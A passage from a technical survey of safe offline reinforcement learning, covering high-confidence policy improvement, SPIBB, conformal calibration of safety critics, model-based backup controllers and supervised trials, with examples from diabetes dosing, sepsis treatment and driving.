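where $D$ is the log, $a(D)$ is the algorithm's output, and $g$ is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user defines. The probability is over logs, not over runs of the policy. With $\delta=5\%$, up to one log in twenty may lead to an unacceptable policy, and that policy would be unacceptable for as long as it is in use. An answer of "no solution found" counts as acceptable. If an algorithm returns a policy for only 6% of logs, five out of six of those policies could be unsafe without breaking the promise.

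The test data can also be used for only one attempt. An engineer who gets a refusal, adjusts the algorithm and tests again on the same data is starting to search for a policy that happens to pass. In twenty independent attempts with unsafe candidates, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a simulated patient with diabetes, using a policy that chose insulin doses before meals. They required that the new policy not increase a measure of low blood sugar compared with the initial policy. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that violated this constraint, while a standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often returned one that did. With one to five months of data, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm could improve on the initial policy. Each run was a single day with few decisions, which keeps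 importance weights manageable. They class the algorithm as *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning that its test relies on reasonable but false assumptions, for example that an average over a finite log is exactly normally distributed.

"No worse than before" is a weak promise when the log is mostly unsafe. If the drivers in the log crash in 30% of runs, a policy that crashes in 29% passes. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose any floor on performance, which could be a fixed cost limit if performance is the safety score. A strict floor makes refusal more likely, because the log must contain enough evidence about a policy much safer than the one that generated it. The same tools were later used in other fields. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) uses the 2015 bound to keep recommendations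 above a threshold, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the split and safety test to language models.

Haroon and Fleming also built a procedure that can refuse to certify, but it certifies the training data, not the policy. They score every run with their learned safety value, and someone labels 200 randomly chosen runs as over or under the cost limit. The procedure first tests whether more than a quarter of the top 15% of runs by score could be unsafe. About 30 of the labeled runs fall in that group, and the test passes if no more than four of them are unsafe. The procedure then tries larger selections until one fails. The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%, regardless of how good the scores are.

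The procedure certified a selection on four of 15 DSRL tasks. Policies cloned from the chosen runs were within the cost limit on all four, and also on eight of the 11 tasks where it did not certify one. Someone with a log and 200 labels can therefore check the composition of the training set. This check does not guarantee that a policy cloned from that data will stay within the limit, because even a clone of entirely safe runs can exceed it.

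### Changing the policy only where the data is thick

*Safe policy improvement* avoids large weights by limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend it to several objectives, such as reward and safety. Their method builds a model of the world by counting outcomes in the log, and assigns each state-action pair an error bound $e(s,a)$ that shrinks as its count grows. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

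$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon$$

and must look no worse than the behaviour policy on any objective. Where the data is thick, $e$ is small and the policy can change a lot. Where it is thin, the policy stays close to what the drivers did.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value on each objective is then at most $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the behaviour policy's in every state, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. The theorem requires a finite number of states and a single, known behaviour policy, though earlier work shows that an estimate of that policy can suffice. It does not require a concentrability coefficient, which Satija and colleagues consider impractical to estimate. But the bound is loose: with $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of at most 1 per step and $\epsilon=0.01$, the permitted loss is 100, which is the discounted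 total from incurring the maximum cost at every step forever.

In practice the method did much better than that. Satija and colleagues tested it on 100 random grid worlds with pits, using logs of 10 to 2,000 runs. Average failure rates were below the permitted 10%, although raising $\epsilon$ to 1 increased failures. A failure meant doing worse than the behaviour policy, which in some tests moved at random 90% of the time, so a policy could pass while spending more steps in pits than the task's limit of two. They also describe how to enforce a fixed limit. The algorithm adds the estimated improvement to the behaviour policy's measured result, subtracts the error bound, and returns "no solution found" if the total misses the limit.

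Falling back on the behaviour policy makes most sense when that policy is competent, as doctors' treatment decisions are more likely to be than the driving in a mostly unsafe log. Satija and colleagues also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, grouped into 750 states. In 722 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). An ordinary learner recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, and one of the constrained policies did so in only 93. The ordinary learner had an estimated survival return of about 98 out of 100, compared with 65 for the doctors. But that estimate came from off-policy evaluation on the same kind of records, and it more plausibly reflects how unreliable such estimates are for rare treatments than a real improvement of that size.

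### Calibrating a learned threshold

Conformal calibration adjusts the threshold on a learned safety value until held-out tests support it. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, apply it to SafeFQL, which combines a worst-violation critic with a policy that generates an action in one step. Because the critic may wrongly rate a state as safe, they look for a threshold stricter than zero, below which the finished policy actually stays safe.

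The procedure samples $N$ states that the critic rates as safe, runs the policy from each, and counts the $k$ runs that violate a rule. If

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta,$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$, the policy stays safe from at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of such states. If too many runs fail, the procedure lowers the threshold. The guarantee is "finite-sample" because it holds for any $N$ and doesn't need the critic to be accurate. It covers a share of starting states and not each one, so all the failures could be at the same junction.

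With no failures, the condition becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N\le\beta$. For 1% and 95% confidence, $N$ is 299, exactly the number of clean test runs that the same claim would need without any critic. With three failures it is 773. The calibration is therefore a way of using test runs, not a substitute for them. (The theorem as printed stops the sum one term earlier, which would let a single clean run certify any $\epsilon$, and it states its conclusion about the critic's value instead of the policy's. The proof contains the version given here.)

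In SafeFQL, the test runs come from the simulator. The calibrated threshold stayed at zero on four of six tasks and moved to −0.07 on the hopper and −0.04 on Walker2d. Nobody could have calculated these values from the log, because it records what happened under the behaviour policy, not the new one.

Calibrating on logged states instead would break the method's central assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the later ones could swap places without changing any probabilities. Suppose a critic is wrong in 1% of logged states, all of them at high speed, and high speed makes up 2% of the log. The critic is then wrong in half of the logged high-speed states, so if a new policy spends 60% of its time at high speed, the critic will be wrong in 30% of the states it visits. Using the calibrated critic to filter the policy's actions changes which states it visits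 once more. Reweighting the log to match the new policy would fix this in principle, but that again requires the importance weights. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) updates its uncertainty estimates as new observations arrive, which an offline learner can't do.

### Knowledge from outside the log

Measuring a car's braking can do more to establish safety than collecting millions of logged runs. Suppose a car always brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more. From its speed limit of 20 metres per second, it stops within 33.3 metres. If it makes ten decisions a second, it travels at most 2 metres between them. A backup controller that brakes fully whenever a stationary obstacle is within 36 metres will therefore prevent a collision, whatever the learned policy does beyond that distance. The guarantee holds even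 if the policy was learned from the log in which nobody braked. It depends on the measured braking, the speed limit and sensors that see 36 metres ahead, all of which an engineer can test on a closed track.

*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for automated driving. It initialises a flow policy from offline data. A controller based on a model of the car and a barrier function then checks each action before the car executes it. This check does not depend on what the logged drivers did, as a barrier learned from the log would.

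Even when the exact dynamics are unknown, a model with a bounded error can still help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes this approach as an alternative to importance sampling. Suppose that for every state and action the policy would use, the model's next-state probabilities are within $\eta$ of the true ones in total variation. Over $H$ steps, a real run then departs from the model's prediction with probability at most $H\eta$. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.0005, a policy that never crashes in the model crashes in at most 1% of real 20-step runs. A major advantage over importance weights is that the error grows linearly with the length of the run instead of exponentially.

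$\eta$ is hard to establish. To show from data alone that one action in one state has an unexpected outcome less than 0.05% of the time, you need about 6,000 records of that action in that state, none with an unexpected outcome. *Bootstrapping with Models* instead estimates the uncertainty by retraining a model on random resamples of the log, and describes its bounds as approximate. If no driver braked, none of the resamples contains braking, and the models may all make the same wrong prediction. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) obtains tighter bounds than the 2015 method, but assumes that the policy's true value function belongs to a class the user has chosen. This assumption can't be confirmed from the log.

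A small supervised trial avoids these assumptions about coverage. The finished policy drives the car while a safety driver sits ready with a second brake pedal. If the testers count every intervention as a failure, 100 runs without a failure bound the failure rate at 3% with 95% confidence. The trial has to sample the conditions in which the policy will be used, and the bound no longer applies once someone retrains the policy. But the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how long each run is or on how many of the logged drivers crashed.
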